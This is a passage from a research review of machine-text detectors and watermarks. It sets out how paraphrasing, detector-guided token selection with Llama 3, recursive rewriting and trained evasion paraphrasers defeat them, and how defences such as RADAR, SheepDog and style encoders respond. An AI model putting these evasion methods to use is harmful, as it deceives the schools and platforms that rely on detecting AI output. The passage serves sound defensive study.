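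A statistical detector doesn't need such examples, because it uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. GLTR uses the probability of each word. Fast-DetectGPT tests whether the words are more probable than alternatives in the same positions. Both methods work only if language models use probable words more often than people do.

A watermark detector looks for a signal that the developer of a language model built into the model's output. In the KGW watermark, a program splits the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before each token and makes the green tokens slightly more probable. The detector counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, a human text of 200 tokens will contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A watermarked text with 140 green tokens is 5.7 standard deviations above the human average,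 which almost never happens by chance. If a paraphrase reduces the count to 110, the text is only 1.4 standard deviations above average, and about one human text in twelve would score as high.

The KGW watermark uses the preceding tokens to choose each green list, so changing one word can also destroy the signal in the next. The Unigram watermark uses the same list throughout, so it doesn't have this weakness.

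### The first attacks

In 2023, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues showed that paraphrasing could get machine-written text past the detectors of the time. Their paraphraser, DIPPER, is an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 model. They also proposed a defence, in which the company behind a language model stores everything the model writes and checks suspicious texts against that record. In *Detection Avoidance Techniques for Large Language Models*, Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2025) point out that the company has to offer this service and that it can't cover models people run privately. It therefore can't cover a Llama 3 model running on someone's own computer.

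In *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) fed paraphrases back into the paraphraser several times, a method they called recursive paraphrasing. They also argued that even an ideal detector must trade off missing machine text against wrongly flagging human text. If the two were statistically identical, any detector that caught 80% of machine text would also flag 80% of human text.

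### One unguided paraphrase by Llama 3

The main experiment with Llama 3 is in *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight detectors with Llama 3 8B as the paraphraser. For the six detectors that don't use a watermark, the researchers took 2,000 machine-written and 2,000 human-written texts from the MAGE collection. To get watermarked texts, they had Llama 3.1 8B continue the first 20 words of each machine-written text with a watermark switched on. They instructed the paraphraser to keep the meaning and change the style, without mentioning detectors.

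| Detector | AUC, original | AUC, paraphrased | Detection rate at 1% false positives, original | Detection rate at 1% false positives, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.789 | 0.794 | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 0.745 | 0.762 | 18.2% | 11.9% |
| MAGE | 0.975 | 0.970 | 76.8% | 61.6% |
| RADAR | 0.767 | 0.881 | 12.4% | 14.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.666 | 0.873 | 32.3% | 32.6% |
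| GLTR | 0.726 | 0.782 | 17.4% | 4.9% |
| KGW watermark | 1.000 | 0.841 | 100.0% | 29.5% |
| Unigram watermark | 1.000 | 0.927 | 99.9% | 60.9% |

Paraphrasing weakened both watermarks, KGW more than Unigram, as expected from how KGW chooses its lists. AUC rose for five of the other six detectors, by a lot for RADAR and Fast-DetectGPT.

But the detection rate at 1% false positives rose only for those two, by 32 and 6 texts out of 2,000, and fell for the other four. The two increases may well be chance. So the paraphrases were easier to rank above human texts, but a school with a strict limit on false accusations would not have caught more of them.

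An invented example shows how a paraphrase can raise a detector's AUC while the detector catches fewer machine-written texts. Suppose the scores of 100 human texts are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9, and the detection threshold is 0.9. Of ten machine-written texts, three score 0.95 and seven score 0.3. The detector catches three of the ten, and its AUC is only 0.40 because most machine texts score below most human ones. After a paraphrase, all ten score 0.85. The AUC rises to 0.93, but the detector catches none of them.

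The abstract gives different figures for the two small rises, putting the increase in the detection rate at 8.57% for RADAR and 15.03% for Fast-DetectGPT, whereas the rates in the table imply 12.9% and 0.9%. The abstract's figures are meant to be relative changes, like those it gives for guided paraphrases, which match the published rates apart from rounding. The abstract of the NeurIPS conference version by Cheng and colleagues repeats the two figures. The average fall for unguided paraphrases, given as 30.27%, doesn't match the table either (the eight detectors average 32.9%), so the percentages for unguided paraphrases probably come from a different run. The discrepancy matters little in practice, since even a 15.03% increase on a detection rate of 32.3% is less than five percentage points.

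*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) found the same pattern in a more recent experiment with a different paraphraser, DIPPER. It tested nine detectors on text that DIPPER had paraphrased once. AUC rose for five of them, but all nine detected fewer texts at a 1% false positive rate. Binoculars, a statistical detector that compares the probabilities from two language models, went from an AUC of 0.854 to 0.935, while its detection rate fell from 74% to 68%. Three of the five detectors with a higher AUC were versions of Fast-DetectGPT, so the five results don't represent five separate methods.

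### Why the paraphrases look more machine-written

Perplexity explains much of the rise in AUC. If a language model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n),

which is 1 divided by the typical (geometric mean) probability of a token. Cheng and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to measure samples of 100 texts. The original machine-written texts had an average perplexity of 14.94 and the human texts 15.02, so predictability alone could hardly separate them. Llama's unguided paraphrases averaged 9.28. A typical token in a paraphrase therefore had a probability of about 11%, compared with about 7% in a human text.

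The standard deviation also shrank, from 10.40 for the original machine texts to 3.86 for the paraphrases. Some of the originals must have been extremely predictable, and a statistical detector catches these at a strict threshold. Paraphrasing makes such texts less predictable and the surprising ones more predictable. This would explain why GLTR's AUC rose slightly while its detection rate dropped from 17.4% to 4.9%.

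Cheng and colleagues attribute the lower perplexity to Llama 3 being a better model than those that wrote the original texts, which include the first LLaMA. If they are right, the paraphrase replaces an older model's traces with Llama 3's own, which modern detectors recognise more easily. A result in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) supports this explanation. Fast-DetectGPT scored 96.8 (apparently an AUC in percent) on text written by Llama 3 8B, far above its 66.6 on the mixed originals from MAGE.

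The second result comes from comparing Cheng and colleagues' experiment with Shill and Nandi's. RADAR's AUC started at 0.767 in one and 0.874 in the other, but after paraphrasing it was 0.881 and 0.857, respectively. Fast-DetectGPT also reached similar AUCs (0.873, and between 0.849 and 0.913) from quite different starting points. This is roughly what we would expect if the paraphraser largely determines the score, since the original author would then make little difference after paraphrasing. However, the two experiments also used different paraphrasers.

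Even before any paraphrasing, how well a detector works depends heavily on which model wrote the text. Shill and Nandi found that Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000, but had an AUC of only 0.430 on text from MPT, an older model, when MPT picked its words with some randomness. Whether paraphrasing appears to help or hurt a detector can therefore depend on which models wrote the test texts. Paraphrasing ChatGPT's text, for example, cannot raise the AUC, because it is already at its maximum.

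The perplexity figures probably exaggerate the effect somewhat, because they come from Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the paraphraser, which makes the paraphraser's wording especially predictable. The paper even calls the paraphraser Llama 3.1 when discussing perplexity, although it says Llama 3 when describing the experiment. The difference would be smaller for a detector built on an unrelated model.

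### Letting a detector choose the words

In Cheng and colleagues' guided attack, Llama 3 8B still writes the paraphrase, but a detector influences every token:

1. Llama proposes up to 50 likely next tokens.
2. A trained detector, the guide, scores the paraphrase so far with each of these tokens added.
3. The program keeps the token that makes the text look most human to the guide, then moves on to the next position.

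This attack uses Llama's probabilities only to determine which tokens are candidates, whereas ordinary paraphrasing picks the next token at random in proportion to its probability. Neither Llama nor the guide needs further training, but the attacker needs the probabilities of many possible tokens, which is one reason to use an open-weight model. The attacker runs the guide on their own computer and never queries the detector they want to fool.

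Cheng and colleagues tried four guides. The table shows the results for two of them.

| Detector under attack | Detection rate, original | Detection rate, guided by RoBERTa-Large | Detection rate, guided by RADAR | AUC, guided by RoBERTa-Large | AUC, guided by RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 16.3% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.147 | 0.538 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 18.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.323 | 0.464 |
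| MAGE | 76.8% | 14.2% | 20.1% | 0.769 | 0.815 |
| RADAR | 12.4% | 4.4% | 3.1% | 0.768 | 0.723 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.338 | 0.452 |
| GLTR | 17.4% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.400 | 0.433 |
| KGW watermark | 100.0% | 13.1% | 11.7% | 0.769 | 0.741 |
| Unigram watermark | 99.9% | 29.4% | 29.1% | 0.827 | 0.777 |

Detection rates fell for every detector, whichever one was the guide. RADAR's AUC held up best. With RoBERTa-Large as the guide, it was 0.768, against 0.767 for the original texts, because the guidance cancelled the gain from ordinary paraphrasing. At the strict threshold, RADAR's detection rate still fell by nearly two thirds, from 12.4% to 4.4%.

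The main result is an average relative reduction of 87.88% in the detection rate. This average gives all eight detectors equal weight, but five of them caught less than a third of machine-written texts before any attack. A school using RADAR at this threshold would have missed 88% of machine-written essays without any paraphrasing and 96% with guided paraphrasing. In practice, the large losses were for the two watermarks, whose detection rates fell by 87 and 71 percentage points, and for MAGE, whose rate fell by 63. MAGE's high initial rate may partly reflect its training, which used the collection that supplied the test texts.

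Cheng and colleagues compared their method with watermark stealing, an attack that first learns how a watermark works, on text from Llama 2 7B with the KGW watermark. The detector caught 98.9% of the original texts, about 16% after watermark stealing, and 4.5% after a paraphrase guided by RADAR. After an ordinary paraphrase it caught 54.9%, nearly twice the 29.5% in the main experiment, so the strength of the same watermark varies a lot with the model and settings.

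### Do detectors share a picture of human text?

Cheng and colleagues argue that the attack transfers between detectors because good detectors converge on classifying the same kinds of text as human, since they all have to avoid flagging human writing. Text steered to pass one detector would then tend to pass the others.

Several AUCs are well below 0.5, the value expected if detectors could not tell the guided paraphrases from human writing. With RoBERTa-Large as the guide, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.338, so it rated the human text as more machine-like than the paraphrase in about two thirds of pairs. RoBERTa-Large itself did this in 85% of pairs. MAGE and RADAR, however, still rated the paraphrase as more machine-like in most pairs. The eight detectors therefore don't all rely on the same cues, though some evidently share them, most obviously the two RoBERTa detectors, which OpenAI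 trained to recognise GPT-2 text.

Shared criteria between the guide and the target detector can't explain the watermark results, because a watermark detector only counts green tokens and the guide has no access to the green list. The guide probably helped just by making Llama change more words. Three rounds of ordinary paraphrasing had a similar effect on KGW, lowering its detection rate to 15.5%.

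The cue shared by the statistical detectors may be predictability. The guide often rejects Llama's most probable token, and perplexity rose from 9.28 for unguided paraphrases to between 14.26 and 17.11 for guided ones, about the same as human text. Consistent with this, the MAGE guide produced the highest perplexity and the lowest AUCs for both Fast-DetectGPT (0.301) and GLTR (0.338). The pattern is less clear for the other three guides. RADAR and RoBERTa-Large produced the same average perplexity, but Fast-DetectGPT's AUC was 0.452 with one and 0.338 with the other.

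If predictability is the main cue, some of the success has little to do with the detector's guidance, because a program that picked at random among Llama's 50 candidates would also produce less predictable text. Comparing that program with the guided version would show how much the guidance adds, as the control experiment in the lie-detection study showed how much Llama's adversarial instructions added.

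Transfer could also be weaker in practice than in these tests. All four guides and all eight targets are public research detectors, several of them from 2019. A school is more likely to use a commercial product whose training data and methods are secret.

### What the paraphrases lost

GPT-4o rated how well 100 paraphrases kept the meaning of the originals, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (approximately equivalent). Ordinary paraphrases averaged 4.75, and guided ones averaged between 4.45 and 4.54, depending on the guide. Across all guides and three sets of texts, 87% of the guided paraphrases got a 4 or a 5.

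The gap of 0.27 in average rating between ordinary paraphrases and those guided by RoBERTa-Large is small but probably real, since with 100 texts in each group it is nearly three times its standard error. Cheng and colleagues say the difference isn't statistically significant because the error bars overlap, but those bars are standard deviations, which describe how much individual ratings vary rather than how uncertain the averages are.

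A rating of 3 means that important details differ. In one set of 100 texts, 7 ordinary and 15 guided paraphrases scored 3 or lower. Such changes don't affect the detector's output, but they may matter to a student who hands in the essay.

GPT-4o also seems to have rated the paraphrases leniently. One original text described a plagiarism detection system that researchers had built to deal with false positives. The guided paraphrase criticised existing software for missing cases but never mentioned false positives, and GPT-4o still gave it a 5. Llama's ordinary paraphrase of the same text kept the point about false positives. No people rated the paraphrases, so the ratings are better evidence of the gap between the two methods than of how faithful either one is.

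### Paraphrasing again and again

An attacker can also paraphrase the paraphrase. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, this did little against RADAR, whose AUC rose from 0.881 after one round to 0.893 after three, while its detection rate fell from 14.0% to 11.7%. Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 32.6% to 27.6%. The average quality rating fell to 4.26, lower than for any of the guided attacks. Repetition was more useful against watermarks, because each round replaces more of the marked words.

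*PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) is a benchmark built around repeated paraphrasing. It starts from 16,233 human texts, mostly single sentences, and adds versions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and machine texts paraphrased once and three times. Llama 3 8B was one of three models that paraphrased the human texts, but the paper's data summary doesn't list a model for the repeated paraphrases of machine text.

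Most of the eleven detectors failed even on machine text that hadn't been paraphrased, so the results are less dramatic than the abstract's claim that detectors "fail catastrophically" on repeatedly paraphrased text. Seven of the detectors were general language models prompted to do the job, and none had an AUC above 0.54. GLTR and Binoculars were not much better. RADAR was the only strong detector. Its AUC when comparing a human sentence with a machine-written one was 0.910 before three rounds of paraphrasing and 0.909 after.

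Fast-DetectGPT did perform worse in the same test, falling from 0.787 to 0.606, whereas Llama 3 paraphrases had raised its AUC on the longer texts from MAGE. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much newer than many of the models in MAGE, and Fast-DetectGPT may have recognised Gemini's unparaphrased text more easily than the paraphrases. Short texts are also harder for this detector. Shill and Nandi found that cutting texts to 50 words reduced its detection rate from 72% to 32%.

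RADAR's AUC of 0.91 is again a poor guide to how well it works when false positives must be rare. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 14% of the machine-written sentences, with or without paraphrasing.

### Newer tests and a detector that flags too much

In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) had Mistral 7B rewrite machine-written texts three times, with instructions to make them sound more human. A RoBERTa detector caught all the originals and 95% of the rewritten texts, and its average score fell from 0.9999 to 0.9491. Creanga and Dinu conclude that the rewriting made the texts easier to detect, but these figures show a slight decline in detection.

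The researchers attribute the high scores to varied vocabulary. Verb diversity, the number of different verbs divided by the total number of verbs, rose from 0.77 to 0.92, while human texts averaged only 0.57. But the rewrites averaged 18 verbs, compared with about 50 in the collection's machine-written texts. Shorter texts repeat fewer verbs regardless of who writes them, so much of the rise could be due to length.

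The same detector also labelled 76.3% of human-written research abstracts as machine-written. A detector that flags so much formal prose will also catch most paraphrases. Similarly, rewording phishing emails seemed not to fool Grok-3 because it flagged so many ordinary emails. When Creanga and Dinu raised the threshold far enough to remove the false positives, the detector caught only 1.2% of machine texts. A threshold in between should have worked better, because they also report an AUC of 1.000 for each type of text.

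Ordinary paraphrasing also had a limited effect on recent detectors in other tests. In *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, a T5 paraphraser lowered Fast-DetectGPT's score on Llama 3 8B's text from 96.8 to 95.3, and a new statistical detector called SurpMark lost less than half a point. Trained detectors can lose more. *ARB* (2026), a detector benchmark paper, reports that classifiers that were nearly perfect on ChatGPT's answers lost 12 to 13 points of balanced accuracy when the answers were translated, summarised or paraphrased.

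Paraphrasers built for evasion are much more dangerous to detectors. *Your Language Model Can Secretly Write Like Humans* (2025) reports that instructions to write like a person still leave detectable machine-like traits. Its attack therefore also models machine-like word choices and subtracts them from the language model's probabilities during generation. Schneider and colleagues trained a paraphraser to hide text from DetectGPT, the slower predecessor of Fast-DetectGPT. Over repeated passes, the detection rate for text by a small Qwen model fell from 88.6% to 8.7%.

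*StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a paraphraser against several detectors at once. The paraphraser reduced the average detection rate across four detectors, including MAGE and Binoculars, to 2.4% at a 1% false-positive rate. It also worked on detectors that weren't used in its training. The abstract doesn't name the model they trained. Cheng and colleagues' attack needs no such training, but it runs a detector on up to 50 candidates for every token, whereas a trained paraphraser writes at normal speed.

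### People who paraphrase their own writing

The tests of these attacks all compare paraphrased machine text with unaltered human text. But people also use language models to reword their own writing. Shill and Nandi therefore ran DIPPER on the human texts as well, keeping the thresholds that flagged about 1% of the unaltered ones.

| Detector | AUC, nothing paraphrased | AUC, only machine text paraphrased | AUC, both paraphrased | Paraphrased human texts flagged |
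|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo version) | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 20% |
| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 3% |
| RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT's answers | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 7% |

The gains in AUC disappeared once both the human and machine text had been paraphrased, and all nine detectors did worse than on unaltered text. Much of the apparent improvement in detecting machine text came from detecting DIPPER's paraphrasing. The same thing happened to the fake-news classifiers whose AUC fell to about 62% when the real articles had passed through the same models as the fake ones.

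The 14% and 20% are false accusations if the rule only forbids having AI write the essay, but correct verdicts if it forbids any use of AI. PADBen tests the narrower rule directly by having detectors tell paraphrased human sentences from paraphrased machine sentences. RADAR's AUC was 0.748 when it could compare two sentences and 0.633 when it saw only one. With single sentences, it caught 1.6% of the machine ones at a 1% false positive rate. Cheng and colleagues paraphrased only the machine-written texts, so we don't know how many human-written texts the eight detectors would have flagged after Llama 3 paraphrased them.

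## Recognising paraphrases and training classifiers to withstand them

To counter paraphrase attacks, a platform can try to detect that a language model has reworded a text, or try to classify the text correctly regardless of who or what reworded it. Detection is sometimes easy. In the lie-detection experiment, simple classifiers separated Llama 3.3's rewrites from the originals almost perfectly. But detecting a paraphrase only shows that someone used a language model, which many honest people do.

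### Why recognition is not enough

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts. Of these, 100 are misinformation paraphrased to get past the classifier, 2,000 are innocent posts that their writers tidied up with a language model, and 7,900 are innocent posts written without one. The table compares four ways of choosing which posts to flag (all the figures are invented).

| Method | Attacks flagged | Innocent AI-edited posts flagged | Other innocent posts flagged | Share of flagged posts that are attacks |
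|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect recogniser of AI-edited text | 100 | 2,000 | 0 | 4.8% |
| Recogniser that catches 95% of AI-edited text and wrongly flags 1% of the rest | 95 | 1,900 | 79 | 4.6% |
| Misinformation classifier that catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of innocent posts | 80 | 40 | 158 | 28.8% |
| Perfect recogniser and classifier must both flag the post | 80 | 40 | 0 | 66.7% |

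Even the perfect recogniser flags about 20 innocent posts for every attack it finds. Better technology can't fix this, because many honest people use language models. The misinformation classifier misses a fifth of the attacks but flags far fewer innocent posts.

Recognition is still useful as a second condition, as the last row shows, or for deciding which posts a person should look at first. The last row is optimistic, though, because it assumes that editing by a language model doesn't make the classifier more likely to flag an innocent post. That assumption is often false for fake-news classifiers. For a school that forbids any use of AI, however, recognition is the whole task.

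### Odd words and fluent rewrites

Older attacks changed a few words or characters and often left visible damage, so defenders looked for words that didn't fit. They can find such words by measuring perplexity with a language model, which assigns low probability to an ill-fitting synonym. A fluent paraphrase contains few such words.

Shill and Nandi provide evidence that synonym substitution and paraphrasing shift detector scores in opposite directions. Replacing about a fifth of the words in each text with synonyms made the texts less predictable. Binoculars then detected 30% of the machine-written ones instead of 74%, at a threshold that flags 1% of unaltered human texts. The average log-likelihood score of human texts, a measure of predictability, also shifted away from machine text, by 0.77 times the original gap between the two classes. Paraphrasing with DIPPER instead made human texts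 score more like machine text on Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT.

A filter that flags surprising wording is therefore poorly suited to catching fluent paraphrases, which tend to be predictable. Llama 3 8B's unguided paraphrases, for example, were more predictable than human texts. This also explains why Sultana and colleagues' perplexity filter missed nearly all the rewrites. A defender could flag unusually low perplexity instead, but that tests for machine-written text in general and so has the same base-rate problem.

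A defender also cannot simply undo a paraphrase. Some attacks insert invisible characters, and Shill and Nandi restored 97% of the affected texts exactly by deleting those characters and standardising the remaining ones. The same cleaning restored none of the paraphrased texts.

### Comparing a text with known examples

Another way to recognise machine text is to compare its style with that of a few examples from a known source. In *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text Using Style Representations*, Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024) did this with a neural network that turns a group of texts into a vector describing their style. They trained it on Reddit comments by five million people. Training made the vectors more similar for comments that one person had written at different times, and less similar for comments by different people. A person's writing habits change less over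 time than their topics do, so this training encourages vectors that reflect habits rather than topics.

The detector looks for text from a particular language model by computing one vector for a few known examples and another for the new texts. A high cosine similarity between the two vectors suggests the same source. The network can recognise a new language model without further training, because it treats the model as one more author.

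The researchers measured AUC only over thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of human texts, and rescaled it so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With groups of ten short texts, the detector scored 0.958. OpenAI's older RoBERTa detector, which had no examples to compare with, scored 0.587.

The style detector's score fell as the researchers paraphrased more texts with DIPPER. They then ran DIPPER on the known examples too, and compared each new text with both the original and paraphrased examples. This prevented much of the loss, because the detector could match paraphrased texts by DIPPER's style.

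### Learning style by reversing paraphrases

The 2024 method needs to know which comments came from the same person. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, remove this requirement by defining style as whatever a paraphrase changes. Their training has four steps:

1. Mistral 7B paraphrases a Reddit post that a person wrote.
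2. A style encoder turns the original post into one vector, and a second encoder, which stays fixed, turns it into a vector that describes its meaning.
3. Llama 3.2 1B receives the paraphrase and both vectors, and tries to reproduce the original post word for word.
4. Training adjusts the style encoder and Llama to make the original wording more probable.

Suppose the post is "gonna be late again lol" and the paraphrase is "I will be late once more." The paraphrase and the meaning vector already contain the message, so the style encoder can help Llama mainly by passing on what they lack, such as the slang and the missing capital letter. After training, the researchers keep the encoder and use it to compare texts as before.

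With five known examples, the new method scored 96 on the same kind of restricted AUC (now out of 100), compared with 89 for the best earlier style method. With one example it scored 69, the same as Binoculars, which needs no examples. If the scale is the same as in the 2024 paper, a detector scoring 96 catches about 92% of machine texts on average over the permitted thresholds, and one scoring 69 catches about 38%.

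The researchers then had DIPPER paraphrase a growing share of the machine-written texts, and all the style methods got worse as the share rose. The new method still scored above 90 when most of the texts were paraphrases, but only if the known examples included DIPPER paraphrases. Its score fell much further when none of the examples were paraphrased.

A defender therefore needs samples from the attacker's paraphraser, or from one with a similar style. A platform could download Llama 3 and paraphrase some texts with it, but it couldn't do this for a private model it has never encountered. The researchers also set DIPPER to change relatively few words, which made the test fairly gentle. They didn't paraphrase the human texts, so the results don't show how often people's paraphrases of their own writing would match the known examples.

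The choice of paraphraser in training made little difference. When Llama 3.2 3B replaced Mistral in the first step, the scores were 68 with one example and 96 with five.

### Training on paraphrased copies

The second aim, correct classification, is straightforward in principle. A developer paraphrases the training texts, gives each copy the same label as its original, and trains the classifier on both. Wording that disappears in the copies becomes a less reliable clue, so the classifier has to rely more on what remains. To check whether this works, the developer needs to test the classifier on unaltered texts and on paraphrases by a model whose paraphrases were not used in training.

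In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran all of these tests on an AI-text detector with four classes: human-written text, human text with light AI editing, human text that a model had reorganised, and fully machine-written text. GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 produced the last three classes from BBC news articles, and DIPPER made the paraphrased copies. The detector was Longformer, a relative of BERT that can process long documents.

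| Accuracy on | GPT-4o texts, ordinary training | GPT-4o texts, paraphrases added | Claude texts, ordinary training | Claude texts, paraphrases added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered texts | 98.05% | 98.61% | 97.49% | 96.94% |
| Unaltered texts and DIPPER paraphrases together | 76.95% | 94.75% | 67.89% | 94.91% |
| Test with paraphrases by GPT-5.1, unseen in training | 62.12% | 86.91% | 49.03% | 81.34% |
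| Unaltered texts from the other model (Claude or GPT-4o) | 93.87% | 90.62% | 89.97% | 90.78% |

The second row understates how much paraphrasing lowered accuracy and how much training restored it. The published GPT-4o accuracies are consistent with a test set of 359 unaltered texts and 270 paraphrases. If that was the test set, accuracy on the paraphrases alone rose from 49% to 90%.

The gains also carried over to GPT-5.1, although accuracy was still 8 to 14 points lower than in the DIPPER test. Accuracy barely fell on unaltered text from the model whose writing the detector had been trained on. But the detector trained on GPT-4o's texts lost three points on Claude's, so a developer who tests only on text from the familiar model could miss part of the loss.

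Training with only a quarter of the paraphrases gave much of the benefit, with an accuracy of 90.78% in the second row's GPT-4o test. Adding texts that DIPPER had paraphrased twice brought no further gain, even on a test set that included such texts.

These results depend on Zhao and colleagues' debatable rule that paraphrasing a text doesn't change its label for AI involvement, because the label describes how the text was first written. An article with a few AI corrections therefore still counts as lightly edited after DIPPER has reworded it throughout. A school or publisher could reasonably disagree and regard some of the classifier's "correct" answers as mistakes.

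They also paraphrased only the three classes that already involved AI. A classifier could learn that DIPPER's style rules out a human author, which would help on this test even if it learned nothing else about authorship. That shortcut can't explain the whole gain, because it doesn't distinguish the three AI classes from one another. For a phishing or fake-news classifier with only two classes, it could explain nearly all of the gain. The phishing classifiers that Afane and colleagues retrained on reworded emails may have learned it. Paraphrasing both classes removes the easiest version of the shortcut.

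### RADAR: a paraphraser and a detector in competition

Fixed copies prepare a classifier for one paraphraser. Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, instead trained a paraphraser and an AI-text detector against each other, so that the paraphrases became harder as the detector improved. The paraphraser started as Google's T5-large and the detector as RoBERTa-large. Each round works as follows:

1. The program takes a human text and a machine text that continues the same opening words.
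2. The paraphraser rewrites the machine text.
3. The detector estimates the probability that the rewrite is human-written. The paraphraser receives this number as a reward, and reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded rewrites more probable.
4. The detector trains on all three texts, with the labels "human" for the first and "machine" for the other two.

The rounds continue until the detector stops improving on a separate set of texts. If D(x) is the detector's estimated probability that x is human-written, its training minimises

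−log D(human text) − λ log(1 − D(machine text)) − λ log(1 − D(paraphrase)).

Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.5 because each human text is paired with two machine-written ones. If the detector gives a paraphrase a 90% chance of being human-written, the last term is −0.5 × log(0.1), or 1.15. If it gives the paraphrase a 10% chance, the term is 0.05. Correcting the detector's scores for the paraphrases that fool it most therefore reduces the loss most.

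| AUC, average over text from eight language models | RADAR | Best of six other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered machine text | 0.856 | 0.904 |
| Rewritten by RADAR's own paraphraser | 0.922 | 0.820 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5, unseen in training | 0.857 | 0.651 |

RADAR's robustness came with a loss of about five points of AUC on unaltered text. Some of this loss may be avoidable. In one version of the detector, raising λ to 0.6 improved the AUC from 0.906 to 0.937 on unaltered text and from 0.892 to 0.920 on GPT-3.5's paraphrases. However, Hu and colleagues compared these settings on the evaluation datasets themselves, so the improvement might be smaller on new data.

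In later tests, ordinary paraphrasing again had little effect on RADAR's AUC, but RADAR flagged a lot of human writing as machine text. Hu and colleagues had also used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase human texts, but they counted the results as machine text, so flagging them was a success, whereas Shill and Nandi counted such flags as errors. On a second text collection, Shill and Nandi translated texts into another language and back. RADAR's AUC rose from 0.921 to 0.956 when they did this only to the machine texts, but fell to 0.554 when they did it to both classes, and RADAR flagged 37% of the back-translated human texts. It also flagged 61% of human texts that they had only cut to 50 words.

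### SheepDog: the same verdict in any style

Fake-news classifiers need a different kind of robustness, because paraphrasing an article doesn't make it false. SheepDog, which Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) introduced in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, trains a RoBERTa classifier to give the same verdict on an article in several styles. GPT-3.5 rewrites each training article twice, once in a neutral or professional tone and once in a sensational or emotional one. Training then combines three penalties:

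- one for a wrong verdict on the original article;
- one for any difference between the prediction on the original and the predictions on the two rewrites;
- one for failing to predict which faults GPT-3.5 found in a fake article, such as a lack of credible sources.

Suppose the classifier gives a fake article a 90% probability of being fake, but only 40% after GPT-3.5 rewrites it to sound professional. The first penalty keeps the prediction on the original close to the true label, and the second pushes the two predictions together.

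For the attack, GPT-3.5 rewrote the real test articles in the style of the *National Enquirer* and the fake ones in the style of CNN. PolitiFact and LUN contain mostly political news, and GossipCop contains celebrity news.

| F1 | RoBERTa, original articles | SheepDog, original articles | RoBERTa, restyled articles | SheepDog, restyled articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 87.4 | 88.4 | 76.2 | 81.0 |
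| GossipCop | 74.1 | 75.8 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| LUN | 82.1 | 93.0 | 52.5 | 85.6 |

SheepDog did not worsen classification of unaltered articles and improved it a lot on LUN, whose test articles come from different websites than its training articles. A classifier that has learned the house styles of particular websites does badly on LUN even without an attack.

The rewrites account for nearly all the gain. When Wu and colleagues left them out, F1 on the restyled LUN articles fell to 53.3, hardly better than ordinary RoBERTa. Leaving out the list of faults lowered F1 by less than a point.

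GPT-3.5 wrote both the training rewrites and the attacks, so the table doesn't show how well the protection works against an unfamiliar rewriter. A version that used Llama 2 13B in training comes closer to testing that. It scored 80.8, 74.0 and 81.9 on the same restyled articles, so most of the protection held when GPT-3.5 wrote the attacks.

The method assumes that each rewrite keeps the original article's label. Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 extract the central claim from one version of an article and judge whether the other version supported it. For the professional-sounding rewrites, GPT-3.5 found support in only 86% to 89% of cases. Some of the failures may be GPT-3.5's mistakes, but others probably trained SheepDog to give the same verdict on articles that made different claims.

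### AdSent: removing the tone first

AdSent, which Tahmasebi and colleagues built to resist changes in sentiment, uses Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite each article in a neutral tone before classifying it. The researchers fine-tune the same model as the classifier, using neutral rewrites of the training articles. An attacker who makes a fake story sound calm gains little, because AdSent would have made it calm anyway.

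On the original PolitiFact articles, AdSent and SheepDog had almost the same F1 score (89.9). On neutral rewrites by Llama, AdSent scored 87.8 and SheepDog 83.0. AdSent also did better on articles that GPT-3.5 had restyled after well-known publishers, scoring 84.4 to 87.7 compared with 79.9 to 82.4 for SheepDog. AdSent had not been trained on GPT-3.5's rewrites or on those styles.

The PolitiFact test set has only 90 articles, so the difference on the neutral rewrites amounts to four articles. The comparison also favours AdSent because its classifier is an 8-billion-parameter Llama, while SheepDog uses the much smaller RoBERTa. The researchers tested Llama without fine-tuning but did not test a Llama fine-tuned on the original articles, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from neutral rewriting and how much from the larger model.

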